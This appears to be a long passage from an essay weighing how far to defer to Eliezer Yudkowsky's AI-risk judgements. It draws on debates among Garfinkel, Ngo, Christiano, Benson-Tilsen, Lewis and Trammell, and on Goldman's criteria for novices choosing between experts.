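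This is a flaw in judging people by the numbers they announce, but it may not excuse Yudkowsky. One participant in the thread guessed that he put the overall chance of doom at around 95%. Figures such as 99.99%, which others had heard second-hand, seemed to be the chance "without miracles", that is, if none of his claims was too pessimistic. The participant called this "wildly bad epistemic practice" and wasn't sure that Yudkowsky ever adjusted for the possibility that others were more right than he was.

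### The direction and the numbers

Ngo wanted people to defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, but he never asked them to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities. He saw a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and gave Yudkowsky's worldview only a 15 or 20% chance of being right. There are far too many ideas about the future for one person to examine, so a trusted thinker is most useful for deciding which of them to take seriously.

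A researcher can let someone else guide what they investigate without changing their own beliefs. In September 2022, the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote *Dangers of deference*, a list of warnings. One commenter on it wrote that when a trusted person is confident of something surprising, the commenter makes a note to investigate what that person investigated, and judges it independently.

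Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions. He accepted that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but denied that his probability estimates therefore deserve unusual weight. He argued that by 2022 almost everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously. What they needed to know was whether the danger was closer to 5% or 99%, and originality does little to settle that. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that the community had already learned everything it could from Yudkowsky's judgment about which direction to take. People were still arguing about whether to put effort into research or into stopping the development of AGI, which is also a question of direction.

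As evidence that the direction was sound, Ngo pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He found this more compelling than anything in Garfinkel's essay, but it did not convince Garfinkel. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who warns about nuclear war when almost nobody is thinking about it, then sees people start to build the bombs five years later. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky's early warning counted in his favour, and said his own essay should perhaps have emphasised it more.

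That shift in opinion is good evidence only to the extent that people had their own reasons for it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is a favourable case. He was publicly rather dismissive of AI risk, later changed his mind, and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow. Others may have changed their minds because they already trusted Yudkowsky, and citing their agreement as a reason to trust him would be circular. Nobody in the discussion could say how large each group was.

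### Christiano's nineteen agreements

Paul Christiano's agreement with Yudkowsky is better evidence because Christiano is clearly not a follower, and Yudkowsky had dismissed his alignment proposals in a sentence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published in June 2022 partly as a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano listed 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Ngo called the agreements a significant testament to Yudkowsky's record and expected many other alignment researchers to accept them.

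Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He doubts that people will agree on the danger before dangerous systems exist. He expects that once AI has a large impact, it will transform the world beyond recognition within years, perhaps months. He thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he gave humanity a 50% chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

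Christiano also accepts some of Yudkowsky's technical claims. He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that an AI trained on examples of kind behaviour is more likely to learn to predict whatever produced the examples than to become kind. He also agrees that no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He even endorses the April essay's advice to improve the log odds of success instead of assuming that the problem will turn out to be easy.

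The disagreements are mostly about how much follows from these points, and with how much certainty. Christiano accepts that humanity has to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but he thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. He expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to natural selection, but Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison because people can deliberately shape the result. If people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he would expect it to work across the present range of human behaviour, though it might break down far beyond human abilities. In five of the 27 points, he calls Yudkowsky or his claims overconfident.

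The two lists therefore fit Ngo's distinction well. Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's direction but rejects his certainty. In a comment under the post, Ngo likewise credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but said Yudkowsky was not doing the kind of reasoning that could justify his level of confidence.

Still, Christiano's agreement is an expert opinion, and both men could turn out to be wrong. He also doesn't say which of the shared ideas he first read in Yudkowsky's work, so the two opinions may be less independent than they seem.

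He did reject Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written *AGI Ruin*. By his count, a report from his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of them are missing from that list. Another commenter thought it "insane" to expect progress only from people who had discovered the problem for themselves, since nobody demands this of people working on climate change. Ngo's claim about rare talent is most convincing for the years when the subject barely existed, because by 2022 other people were also finding serious problems.

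The commenter had privately written a similar list of objections when *AGI Ruin* appeared. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. If they were, Ngo counted some people's silence as agreement in Yudkowsky's favour.

### The decade from 2004 to 2014

The boldest claim for Yudkowsky came in a comment probably written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AGI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, and probably still in the top ten after that. He recommended thinking for oneself, but argued that anyone who had split their deference among ten people, and dropped Yudkowsky in 2014, would have missed important things. He had in mind when AGI will arrive, how quickly it will take off, technical alignment and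 p(doom). He also asked Garfinkel to name ten people who deserved at least as much deference.

He later qualified this, saying that Bostrom had probably been slightly better than Yudkowsky, even over twenty years, and that Yudkowsky had been overconfident throughout his career, not only recently. He added that Yudkowsky did not seem to listen to people who disagreed with him or to understand their positions well, so readers should hear his criticisms of other views without deferring to them.

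Since the claim is a comparison, it could be true even if Yudkowsky was often wrong. Very few people were thinking about the subject in 2004. The dates also help him because they exclude the two forecasts, from 1999 and 2001, that Garfinkel considered clear failures, though they include Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, which bears directly on one of the four subjects. Testing the claim would require comparing him with other forecasters of the time, which the commenter did not attempt.

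His correction about Bostrom is a problem for the argument from rare ideas. If Garfinkel was also right about how much *Superintelligence* draws on Yudkowsky, the best person to listen to was someone who had adopted and developed many of Yudkowsky's ideas.

### Are pioneers good judges of their own theories?

After the discussion, Garfinkel argued that, in general, the first person to take an idea seriously need not be the best judge of it. The first person to suspect that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, when others dismissed the theory, is not necessarily the most reliable judge today of whether it did. He also saw no reason to assume that the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation, if he were still alive, would be the best person to say whether it is true.

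Garfinkel suggested that pioneers may even be worse judges than the people who follow them, because they may be attached to a theory and want it to be true and important. Someone who dismisses an idea and later accepts it has shown a little open-mindedness, which the pioneer has had no such occasion to show. Pioneers may also have accepted an idea early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

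Suppose thirty people look at the same thin evidence for a new danger, and a sensible estimate of the risk is 10%. Their estimates will vary, and the person who arrives at 60% is the most likely to give up other plans and write the first essays on it, so the field will begin with a founder who overestimates the risk. His work will still be valuable, because a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to justify a field. This selection effect can produce founders who are good at identifying important risks but poor at estimating their probability.

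Garfinkel still thought that people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal. He and Ngo agreed that pioneers start with an advantage, but disagreed about how much Yudkowsky's record had reduced it. The advantage should also shrink as other capable people study the question. Garfinkel's two analogies are convincing because many specialists have now examined both theories, but they would have been much less convincing as advice about AI risk in 2004.

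Garfinkel used the magnetic storm thought experiment to separate a thinker's influence from his accuracy. He also thought people exaggerated Yudkowsky's influence. Some had suggested that effective altruists might know little about Bayesian reasoning or cognitive bias without Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had learned about both, and about the many-worlds interpretation, from college classes and other reading before he came across the effective altruist or rationalist communities.

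Despite these objections, choosing important work is still evidence of good judgement. Yudkowsky took AI risk seriously many years before most of the academics who now worry about it. But a fair assessment has to include his other choices. He identified one danger that many experts now take seriously, but he was at least as alarmed about nanotechnology, which did not arrive when he expected. That is still an impressive record for someone working almost alone. It justifies closely examining whatever he warns about next, but gives much less reason to accept his estimate of how likely it is.

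### Deferring openly

Benson-Tilsen wrote about the problem again in November 2025, in two LessWrong posts. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI but argued that deferring to him had gone badly.

He used himself as an example. In 2016, when people asked why he was working on decision theory, he would explain that it might reveal what kinds of agents are possible and how to give them values. He now wished he had admitted that he chose the subject mostly because Yudkowsky was studying it, though it also looked interesting and suited his mathematical training. Many others had also followed Yudkowsky's lead. As a result, he thought, the community put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. MIRI's own shift towards public communication by 2024 lends some support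 to this view.

*Dangers of deference* helps explain why following even an excellent thinker can turn out badly. People who defer adopt an opinion without the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't apply it well or revise it correctly when new evidence comes in. They also infer a leader's beliefs from his behaviour, and may adopt a belief he doesn't hold. When many people defer to the same person, they make the same mistakes and leave other possibilities unexplored. One reader replied that deferring is efficient and probably accurate, provided people defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. In 2004, that advice would have steered people away from AI risk altogether.

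Benson-Tilsen thought people had to defer, because nobody can become an expert on more than a few of the questions that matter to them, but he asked them to admit when they were doing it. If a researcher says "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", a critic can check whether Yudkowsky really thinks so and then argue with him. But when everyone presents the opinion as their own, the critic faces an apparent consensus that nobody in particular has to defend. He thought the widespread belief that AGI would arrive within a decade was partly a consensus of this kind.

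Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose work on decision theory had influenced MIRI's, found it strange to call Yudkowsky the best strategist. Dai said Yudkowsky had tried to win by building a safe AI first, without worrying enough that others would copy the attempt. Yudkowsky had believed that a small team could win that race while also doing the extra work of safety. He had also overestimated how quickly researchers would solve hard problems, including decision theory, which Dai considered far from solved some sixteen years later. Dai gave him much of the blame for people's deference to him, because he had written so confidently and done so little to discourage it. Dai also thought he still concentrated on AI takeover at the expense of other risks. Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and that he had written against them. He thought anyone planning a career in the field could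 have studied such questions first.

Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions could take a career to master, so a newcomer could hardly master them before starting. He also thought Dai was judging Yudkowsky against an ideal strategist, when it would be fairer to ask how things would have gone if Yudkowsky had built no community. Another commenter was not sure that things would have gone worse, since Yudkowsky's warnings had drawn many young people into AI. Other participants proposed Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn as rival strategists. Benson-Tilsen thought well of all three but did not think they were on Yudkowsky's level.

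The most useful idea in the exchange was Dai's suggestion that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a strategy. Benson-Tilsen took skill at explaining as strong evidence of skill at choosing, but his own example suggests otherwise. He believed that Yudkowsky had explained the danger better than anyone, and that Yudkowsky's followers had still neglected one of the main ways to avert it.

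In the companion post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen advises people to name the source of an opinion so that listeners don't count it twice. Anyone who adjusts a probability because of what others think should also give the unadjusted figure. A person can have reasons to trust someone without having reasons to believe that person's conclusion, and should say what would end the trust, such as visible errors or false credentials. Benson-Tilsen would treat a trusted thinker as a steward of other people's judgements. Those people can take back control at any time, and he advises them to keep a public record of how the steward has done. He also warns readers not to behave like cult followers, even towards someone who isn't behaving like a cult leader.

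A reader of the first post worried that this might let people avoid argument. The reader thought it was healthier to respond to a challenge by offering the best case for the belief and seeing whether it holds up. Benson-Tilsen answered that people should usually do both, first saying where the belief really came from and then giving the best argument they can.

He also proposed that someone who can't defend a borrowed opinion should send the challenger to the person it came from, and that the community should hold this source to a stricter duty to debate or change their mind. This works only if leaders take part. Christiano had complained in 2022 that people with Yudkowsky's views had not engaged very productively with critics and had often made it hard for critics to engage with them.

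Benson-Tilsen left open how to choose whom to trust. The only method he mentioned was the spot check, in which a reader examines a few of an author's claims closely and judges the rest by the result. With Yudkowsky, the result depends heavily on which claims the reader picks. Someone who checks his account of Chalmers will think much less of him than someone who checks the nineteen points Christiano accepted.

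## The case for judging arguments instead of people

Garfinkel and Ngo disagreed about how much a thinker's track record should count for or against him. That record may hardly matter to a reader who can follow all of his reasoning. Yudkowsky himself defended this position in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a December 2007 essay that was among those from which LessWrong grew.

### How an argument screens off its author

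Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the delinquent's 10%. But if both then present full and equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

Someone who fully understands an argument has little left to learn from the speaker's standing, but knowing the speaker's standing still leaves reason to ask for the argument. Suppose David supports a surprising claim about physics with a detailed argument, while Ernie supports his with several leaps of faith. If Arthur then learns that the two have the same credentials, he should still find David's claim far more plausible.

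Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. The pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and always dry when it is off. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change her answer, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In probability terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

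He arranges truth, argument and expert belief in a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Once a reader fully knows the argument A, the speaker's standing S tells her nothing more about whether the claim H is true:

P(H | A, S) = P(H | A)

Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. True claims of this kind have a good argument behind them 80% of the time, and false ones 20%. A respected specialist accepts a claim 90% of the time when the argument is good and 30% when it is bad.

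| What the reader knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The specialist accepts it | 65% |
| The argument is good | 80% |
| The argument is good and the specialist accepts it | 80% |
| The argument is bad and the specialist accepts it | 20% |

A specialist's opinion is useful only as evidence of whether a good argument exists. A reader who has examined the argument herself no longer needs that evidence. She also no longer needs to consider the specialist's bad reputation. If Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is good, his failed forecast about nanotechnology does not make it worse.

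Now suppose that a claim is true exactly when two steps both hold. The reader has checked the first and found that it holds, but she can't check the second and gives it a 50% chance. A specialist vouches for the second step, and she knows that he endorses true steps of this kind 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. She should raise her estimate to 75%. If the same argument comes from an amateur who endorses true steps 60% of the time and false ones 50% of the time, she should raise it only to about 55%. Until she learns enough to check the second step herself, her estimate should differ by about 20 percentage points depending on who makes the argument.

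Most readers of *AGI Ruin* can follow its point that several groups will soon be able to build dangerous AI, but few can judge whether good behaviour learned in training would carry over to a far more capable system.

Yudkowsky recognised these limits. He wrote that an argument is just impressive noise to a listener who can't understand it. He also wrote that nobody can completely stop relying on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because some steps depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He thought people should believe the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than him when both made the same statement about probability. But he added that "algebra trumps authority", and that he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

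The formula also assumes that the expert has disclosed everything that persuaded him. Yudkowsky builds this into the example by having David and Ernie each say they have given the best explanation they could to anyone. If Harms is right that Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence rests partly on years of failed research, a reader who fully understands *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still lacks some of their evidence.

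One reader of the essay objected that he could rearrange its words and argue just as well that authority screens off evidence. Sometimes it does. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and afterwards write a letter justifying her diagnosis to the patient's insurer. Anyone who already knows the diagnosis will learn little from the letter. Readers of *AGI Ruin* cannot tell whether the 43 reasons produced Yudkowsky's pessimism or he wrote them down to explain an intuition he had built up over years.

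People can also be wrong about how well they judge arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay about people who decline to act on arguments they can't refute, argues that this is often sensible. Its author had never heard a coherent reply to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, and had never met anyone who fully accepted it either. A reader might find the arguments for true claims in some field convincing 90% of the time, and those for false claims 80% of the time. If she is 50% confident in a claim, an argument that convinces her should raise her confidence to only 53%. She might learn more by finding out which knowledgeable people the argument has failed to convince.

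### The dispute over criticising credibility

Some of Garfinkel's readers wanted a rule that only arguments should be judged. A commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* called it "a severe epistemic transgression" to attack someone's credibility instead of his arguments. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was seriously wrong on two or three points, but could disagree with him about them because he had explained his reasoning at length. The commenter thought critics should explain theirs too, and that the community would be worse off if it accepted posts that called out individuals.

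Garfinkel roughly agreed, but held a weaker version of the view. If the community's most engaged members gave people's reliability more than about a fifth of the space they gave to the arguments themselves, he would take it as a sign that the community was unhealthy or unproductive.

He made an exception for people who are less involved. If he had only ten hours to think about the risks of nanotechnology, and no background in chemistry or engineering, he might spend most of that time finding out what different people believed and how much weight to give them, because he would not get far with the technical questions. Another commenter added that there is far more important knowledge than anyone can examine in a lifetime, so people have to decide whom to listen to.

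Judging arguments instead of people is a good rule when a critic has an argument to answer. Someone who says that Yudkowsky is wrong about evolution because he was wrong about nanotechnology hasn't answered his argument about evolution. But a reader who raises her p(doom) only because Yudkowsky announced a high figure is using his credibility as evidence. She has given no argument to refute, so only facts about his reliability can show whether she raised it too far. A community that let people rely on a leader's credibility but not criticise it would protect the kind of trust that most needs checking. The April essay gave readers so little argument to assess that a discussion of Yudkowsky's reliability was a fair reply.

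### What a novice can go on

Garfinkel's ten-hour reader still needs a way to decide whom to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to use, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. He listed five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' ratings of the two (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past records.

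Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, but she can still watch how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, she has some reason to think the first knows more, even if she can't judge any of the answers. Goldman warned that a quick, polished manner is a poor guide, because debaters and witnesses can learn it. Christiano complained that people with Yudkowsky's views had not engaged productively with critics. By Goldman's test, that complaint is useful even to a novice who can't assess the technical disagreements.

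Counting the experts on each side can go badly wrong. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as he is, since they hold the same opinions, and yet their agreement adds nothing to his. Write X for the guru's endorsement of a claim H, and Y for a follower's. The strength of their combined evidence is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

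The last bracket measures what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the bracket are 1 and the bracket equals 1. It also equals 1 if the follower agrees only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong.

Suppose a novice gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, and a guru is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. His endorsement moves her to 50%. The agreement of a hundred blind followers doesn't change that. But if a colleague agrees with the guru 90% of the time when he is right and only 60% when he is wrong, the colleague's agreement raises her estimate to 60%. Goldman thought a colleague's agreement could be informative in this way if the colleague either had separate evidence or had heard the guru's reasons and looked for objections the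 guru had missed. Christiano's agreement with Yudkowsky is valuable because his long list of disagreements shows that he was looking for mistakes.

Credentials are less useful for judging expertise in this field. Goldman treated them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a credential certify that a student has mastered what they consider fundamental. Yudkowsky is self-taught, and when he began, alignment had no established body of knowledge to certify. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build and study machine learning systems, but it may reveal little about whether she can predict what much more powerful systems will do.

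Evidence of bias is often easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cited research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug-company sponsors. He also warned that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract money. In AI, there are financial interests on both sides, because companies that sell AI benefit if people consider it safe, and institutes that raise money to prevent a catastrophe benefit if people think one is likely.

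Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. He gave the example of a forecast that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could check the forecast when he wrote, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps making such forecasts correctly must know something other people don't. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so people have to judge Yudkowsky's reliability from his predictions about smaller matters.

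The forum post *Evaluating expertise* calls a judgement based only on past accuracy a "black box" model. When the record is missing or incomplete, it recommends also building a "clear box" model by asking what about the experts' methods would make them accurate. This is sensible, but it can require knowledge that a novice lacks. Later philosophers have made a similar objection to Goldman's criteria, arguing that only a real expert could apply them thoroughly enough to settle a dispute. Garfinkel's disputed examples ran into the same difficulty.

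### What deference does to those who defer

A novice who chooses well may still come to harm by deferring, for the reasons Benson-Tilsen listed in *Dangers of deference*.

People find it hard to revise a conclusion they adopted out of deference. A researcher might avoid studying the inner workings of neural networks because a respected figure expects the work to fail. If someone then reports a surprising success, she can't tell whether it undermines his reasons, because she never knew them in detail, so she has to wait for him to change his mind. Benson-Tilsen also thought that working on somebody else's reasons was discouraging, because a person can't fully see for herself why the work is worth doing. A researcher who plans to defer whatever she finds out also has less reason to learn anything, so the group takes in less information, including some that might have corrected its leader.

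Guessing a leader's beliefs from his behaviour can also go wrong. Suppose a founder praises an AI company in public so that its managers will keep talking to him. A follower may conclude that the company is safe, and sincerely believe something that the founder only pretended to believe. Other followers may copy the pretence without pursuing any goal that it would serve.

The problems grow when many people defer. Funders who rely on borrowed opinions cannot easily tell good work from a good imitation, which creates opportunities for hype, fraud and grabs for power. People also tend to trust those whom others already trust, so a leader's following can keep growing without any new evidence that he is right. Benson-Tilsen later added in *Tools for deferring gracefully* that deference can create a false moral consensus and make open questions look settled.

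The 2022 list contains no measurements, so it shows how deference could do harm but not how often it does. One commenter went further and compared a deferential community to a forecasting tournament in which almost everyone copies the person they thought was best at the start, which would make the results fairly useless unless that person happened to be very good. Someone replied that most deference is appropriate, so telling everyone to defer less was too blunt, although that advice might suit effective altruists, who were especially deferential. Benson-Tilsen's advice was more moderate. He wanted people to notice whether they were believing what someone had told them or copying a belief they guessed that person held, and to give substantial weight to what they could see for themselves.

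### The case for epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks, thought that effective altruists and rationalists trusted their own judgement far too much. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), he argued that a person's own conviction should count no more than that of any one "epistemic peer", someone equally likely to be right about the question. On most questions, other people know much more than she does, and their views should count for more than hers.

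Lewis asks readers to imagine two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have shared all their evidence, but Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam may find the shape of the leaves decisive, but his 80% already accounts for it, so he would count the leaves twice if he gave his own figure extra weight.

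The case for averaging is stronger for larger groups. If a hundred people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, and their errors are independent, the average will typically be about ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. When one person knows far more than another, Lewis doesn't average their views. He thinks an amateur with her own view should defer to the expert, just as someone who owns a sundial should go by an atomic clock if she can see one.

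Averaging can fail even between equals. Lewis mentions a puzzle from Hal Finney, a contributor to *Overcoming Bias*. Two coins have landed heads, and two people each see a different one. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but once they hear each other's reports, the right answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Lewis treats averaging as an approximation, which works best when people have already shared their evidence, as Adam and Beatrice have.

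Lewis's practical rule is to find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. He gives the example of a student who takes an introductory economics course and concludes that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. Economists know that argument and still disagree about its conclusion, so they probably know something the student doesn't. If someone objects that the experts are biased, Lewis asks whether she is any less biased. Even a biased expert may be more reliable than an amateur, who has her own biases and knows less.

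At about the same time, Yudkowsky defended nearly the opposite view in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that institutions can keep making serious mistakes because the people inside have little incentive to correct them, and that a careful outsider can sometimes spot such a mistake and should be willing to act on it. His main example was the Bank of Japan. He had become confident, from reading economics bloggers, that its policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky reported that the bank's new leadership adopted the policies he favoured and that real growth rose to 2.3%.

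A sceptic later remarked that it would be extraordinary if a casual reader of blogs had identified a policy that could turn round the Japanese economy. Growth after a change of policy is also weak evidence that the policy caused it. Lewis objected instead that Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognised authority. Yudkowsky had therefore chosen between experts, which is the ordinary problem of Goldman's novice, rather than out-thought them all.

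In the discussion of his essay, Lewis said that Yudkowsky's position requires experts to do badly enough in a fair number of cases for a thoughtful outsider to beat them, and requires the outsider to recognise those cases reliably. Lewis doubted both. He described even the best contrarians as "epistemic venture capitalists", who are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He thought that when one of them attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it and investigate, but should not adopt the contrarian's view. He thought the rationalists had one big success, on AI, and little else. A defender of Yudkowsky cited the same group's record as strong evidence against modesty.

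Lewis's rule is hard to apply to AI because it is hard to decide who the experts are. Researchers who build AI systems and researchers who study AI risk give different answers. Lewis acknowledged this problem and gave an example. Astronomers once seemed to be the obvious experts on whether space travel was possible, and many said it was not. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. Someone who deferred to the astronomers would have followed Lewis's rule and reached the wrong answer. Similarly, a person can know how today's neural networks work without being an expert on whether humans could control a much more capable one.

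Modesty can also make groups learn more slowly. A commenter simulated a crowd guessing how much a cow weighed, in which each person combined their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. Individuals did best when everyone gave that average about 78% of the weight, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the group approached the truth. The simulation was unpublished, and its results depended on its assumptions. Lewis accepted that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. He wanted people to pursue their own theories and report what they personally thought, while remembering that they were probably wrong.

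Lewis complained that effective altruists and rationalists were immodest towards outside specialists and showed "fawning obeisance" towards a few thought leaders of their own. He also hoped that his own young field would avoid strong founder effects that did not track the truth. He and Benson-Tilsen both object to deferring to a few leaders, but Lewis wants people to defer more widely, while Benson-Tilsen wants them to look more for themselves. Lewis's approach is more realistic for someone with ten hours to spend on the problem, and Benson-Tilsen's suits someone who is about to spend a career on it.

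### Should members trust one another more than outsiders?

The economist Philip Trammell had long followed a version of Lewis's rule and assumed that effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anyone else. In *Ingroup Deference* (2023), he explained why he partly changed his mind.

He began with a theorem by Robert Aumann. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on whatever they learn. Suppose also that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Then they can't have common knowledge that they disagree. If one announced a higher probability, the other would treat that as evidence and revise their own, and they would keep adjusting until they agreed.

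Trammell applied this to Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg's view because he has spent much less time on the arguments. But Zuckerberg remains unconvinced even though he can see that Yudkowsky has studied the subject for decades. Under Aumann's conditions, that knowledge alone would have moved him toward Yudkowsky's view. So the two must differ in their starting assumptions or in how well they reason, and an onlooker can't assume that the better-informed man is right. Trammell noted that Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone, yet few outsiders think this settles whether Sikhism is true.

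An onlooker may still know how a group came to hold its belief when outsiders don't. In Trammell's example, half of a population initially give some event a probability of one third, and the other half give it one half. A researcher studies the question and ends at one half. Outsiders can't tell whether she started at one third and found evidence or started at one half and found nothing. Since most research of this kind finds nothing, they raise their own estimates by less than two percentage points. But a friend who knows that she started at one third can infer that she found something, and can reasonably adopt her estimate of one half.

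By this test, Trammell would give effective altruists slightly more weight than other people on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. He would give them much more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, since he thought many of them had started with ordinary expectations and changed their minds through research. He would give them less weight on polyamory, because he thought the community attracted people already open to it and had studied the question no more than anyone else.

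He said only "slightly" for AI risk partly because many effective altruists were worried before anyone had done much research, and partly because of who joins the field and who stays. Suppose a thousand people hear the case for AI risk. A hundred of them put the danger at 30%, and the other nine hundred put it at 1%, for an average of about 4%. If sixty of the worried people enter the field and only nine of the others do, the average within the field will be 26%, more than six times the average of the original thousand, even though nobody has learned anything. The same problem affects any pool of AI risk researchers, including the people Garfinkel wanted to weigh equally with Yudkowsky. The concern of someone such as Karnofsky, who was dismissive at first and later changed his mind, is better evidence than the concern of someone who found the danger obvious from the start.

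A critic of deference argued in the comments that adjusted probabilities lead to bad decisions. Suppose a person thinks her plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If she gives both views equal weight and averages the probabilities and the payoffs separately, she gets a 50% chance of $550, worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 by her estimates and $10 by the experts', which averages to $455.

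The second calculation is right, but it isn't a reason to stop deferring. The error was to multiply two averages when the chance of success and the size of the payoff are correlated. If she gives each view a 50% chance of being correct and works out the plan's value under each, she takes full account of the experts and still gets $455. Trammell similarly replied that people can handle such correlations with probabilities in the usual way. The example does show why someone who defers about the danger of AI should find out which possible futures lie behind the experts' estimate, since a single average doesn't show them.

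### Deferring to Yudkowsky reasonably

Yudkowsky's warnings against deference, which Garfinkel acknowledged, are consistent with the 2007 essay. But people who raise money for a cause have to address readers who won't study the arguments. In late 2025, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million, and promoted its work partly by pointing to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A critic commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the EA Forum quoted Clara Collier's hostile review of the book in *Asterisk* and questioned whether Yudkowsky had the technical expertise to be worth listening to.

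Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who said he was speaking for himself, replied that it isn't enough to find some experts who dismiss Yudkowsky, since some experts also think vaccines cause autism. He said the responsible thing was to look at the balance of expert opinion. He thought the experts were fairly split, and that many respected figures, including some who often disagree with Yudkowsky, say he knows enough to deserve a hearing. Sabien said he trusted Hinton on this. When a reader pointed out that people who can assess the arguments don't need a consensus, Sabien agreed and edited his comment to say that his advice, which he summed up as "if you are going to defer, defer reasonably", was for those who were deferring at all.

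This is close to Goldman's advice to consult other experts about an expert, and it answers the charge that Yudkowsky should be ignored. But it doesn't support his level of confidence, because people can think Yudkowsky is worth hearing and still reject his estimate. Sabien added that a split among experts over an existential danger is itself alarming. That is a good reason for caution, since even a modest chance of extinction would be intolerable. But Sabien also endorsed the book, whose title states flatly that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI. A donor who took his advice and went by the balance of opinion among divided experts would end up worried, but with much less confidence than the book expresses.

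## What the founders' forecasts have turned out to show

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence. In Yudkowsky's case, the predictions people argue about most come from a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. It began on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and included a live debate in 2011. MIRI later published it as a 741-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the exchange as having a kind of iconic status among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. People who have read the book closely still disagree about who was right.

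### A brain in a box in a basement

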